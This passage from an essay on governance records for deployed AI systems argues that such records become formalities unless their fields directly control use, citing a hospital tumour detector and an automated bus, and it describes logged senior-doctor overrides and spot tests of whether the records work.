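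People may also undervalue information that they need later. Lewis and colleagues surveyed their interviewees and asked them to share the survey with coworkers. The 31 respondents rated performance measures from live use "not important" more often than any other item, although the lack of these measures came up 20 times in the interviews. Few respondents run systems day to day, which may explain the low ratings. The version of the training data also ranked near the bottom, but without it a deployer can't tell whether an update has changed what the model learned.

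Such records may become a formality. Staff may copy last year's answers, and a busy manager may sign without reading. After an accident, the organisation could use the records to defend itself even though nobody had acted on them. The Paige safety case shows that an argument can look thorough before anyone has attached the evidence. The extra work would be hardest on small hospitals, and it would leave less time for testing.

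This objection is a good argument for a short record whose fields directly control the system, so that they work even if nobody opens the record again. In the hospital's case, the stated use can set which specimen codes the laboratory system accepts, so a breast slide never reaches the prostate detector. A change of software version can switch the results off until someone repeats the local test. For the bus, the limits on use can set the map area where the automated system will engage.

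Automatic blocks could stop some sensible uses, such as a second opinion on a rare tumour, so the hospital can let a named senior doctor override the block after entering a reason. If overrides become routine, staff are probably clicking through the warning, and the hospital should either study the new use properly or stop allowing overrides.

A deployer can also test whether the record works. The hospital could send a breast slide with a dummy patient name through the system and see whether the software blocks it. The operator could report a worn road marking and time how long someone takes to suspend the affected stretch. It also helps to count how often an entry has led to a refusal, a limit or a pause. If none has in several years, an outside reviewer should check a few of the approvals, since it's unlikely that every system fitted perfectly.

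None of the studies discussed here compared deployers that kept such records with deployers that didn't, so the effect on patients or passengers is unknown. But two years after the local test, the hospital may have a new scanner and software three versions newer, and the person who ran the test may have left. Without a record, the hospital couldn't tell which scanner and version the old result applied to, and it would have to repeat the test.
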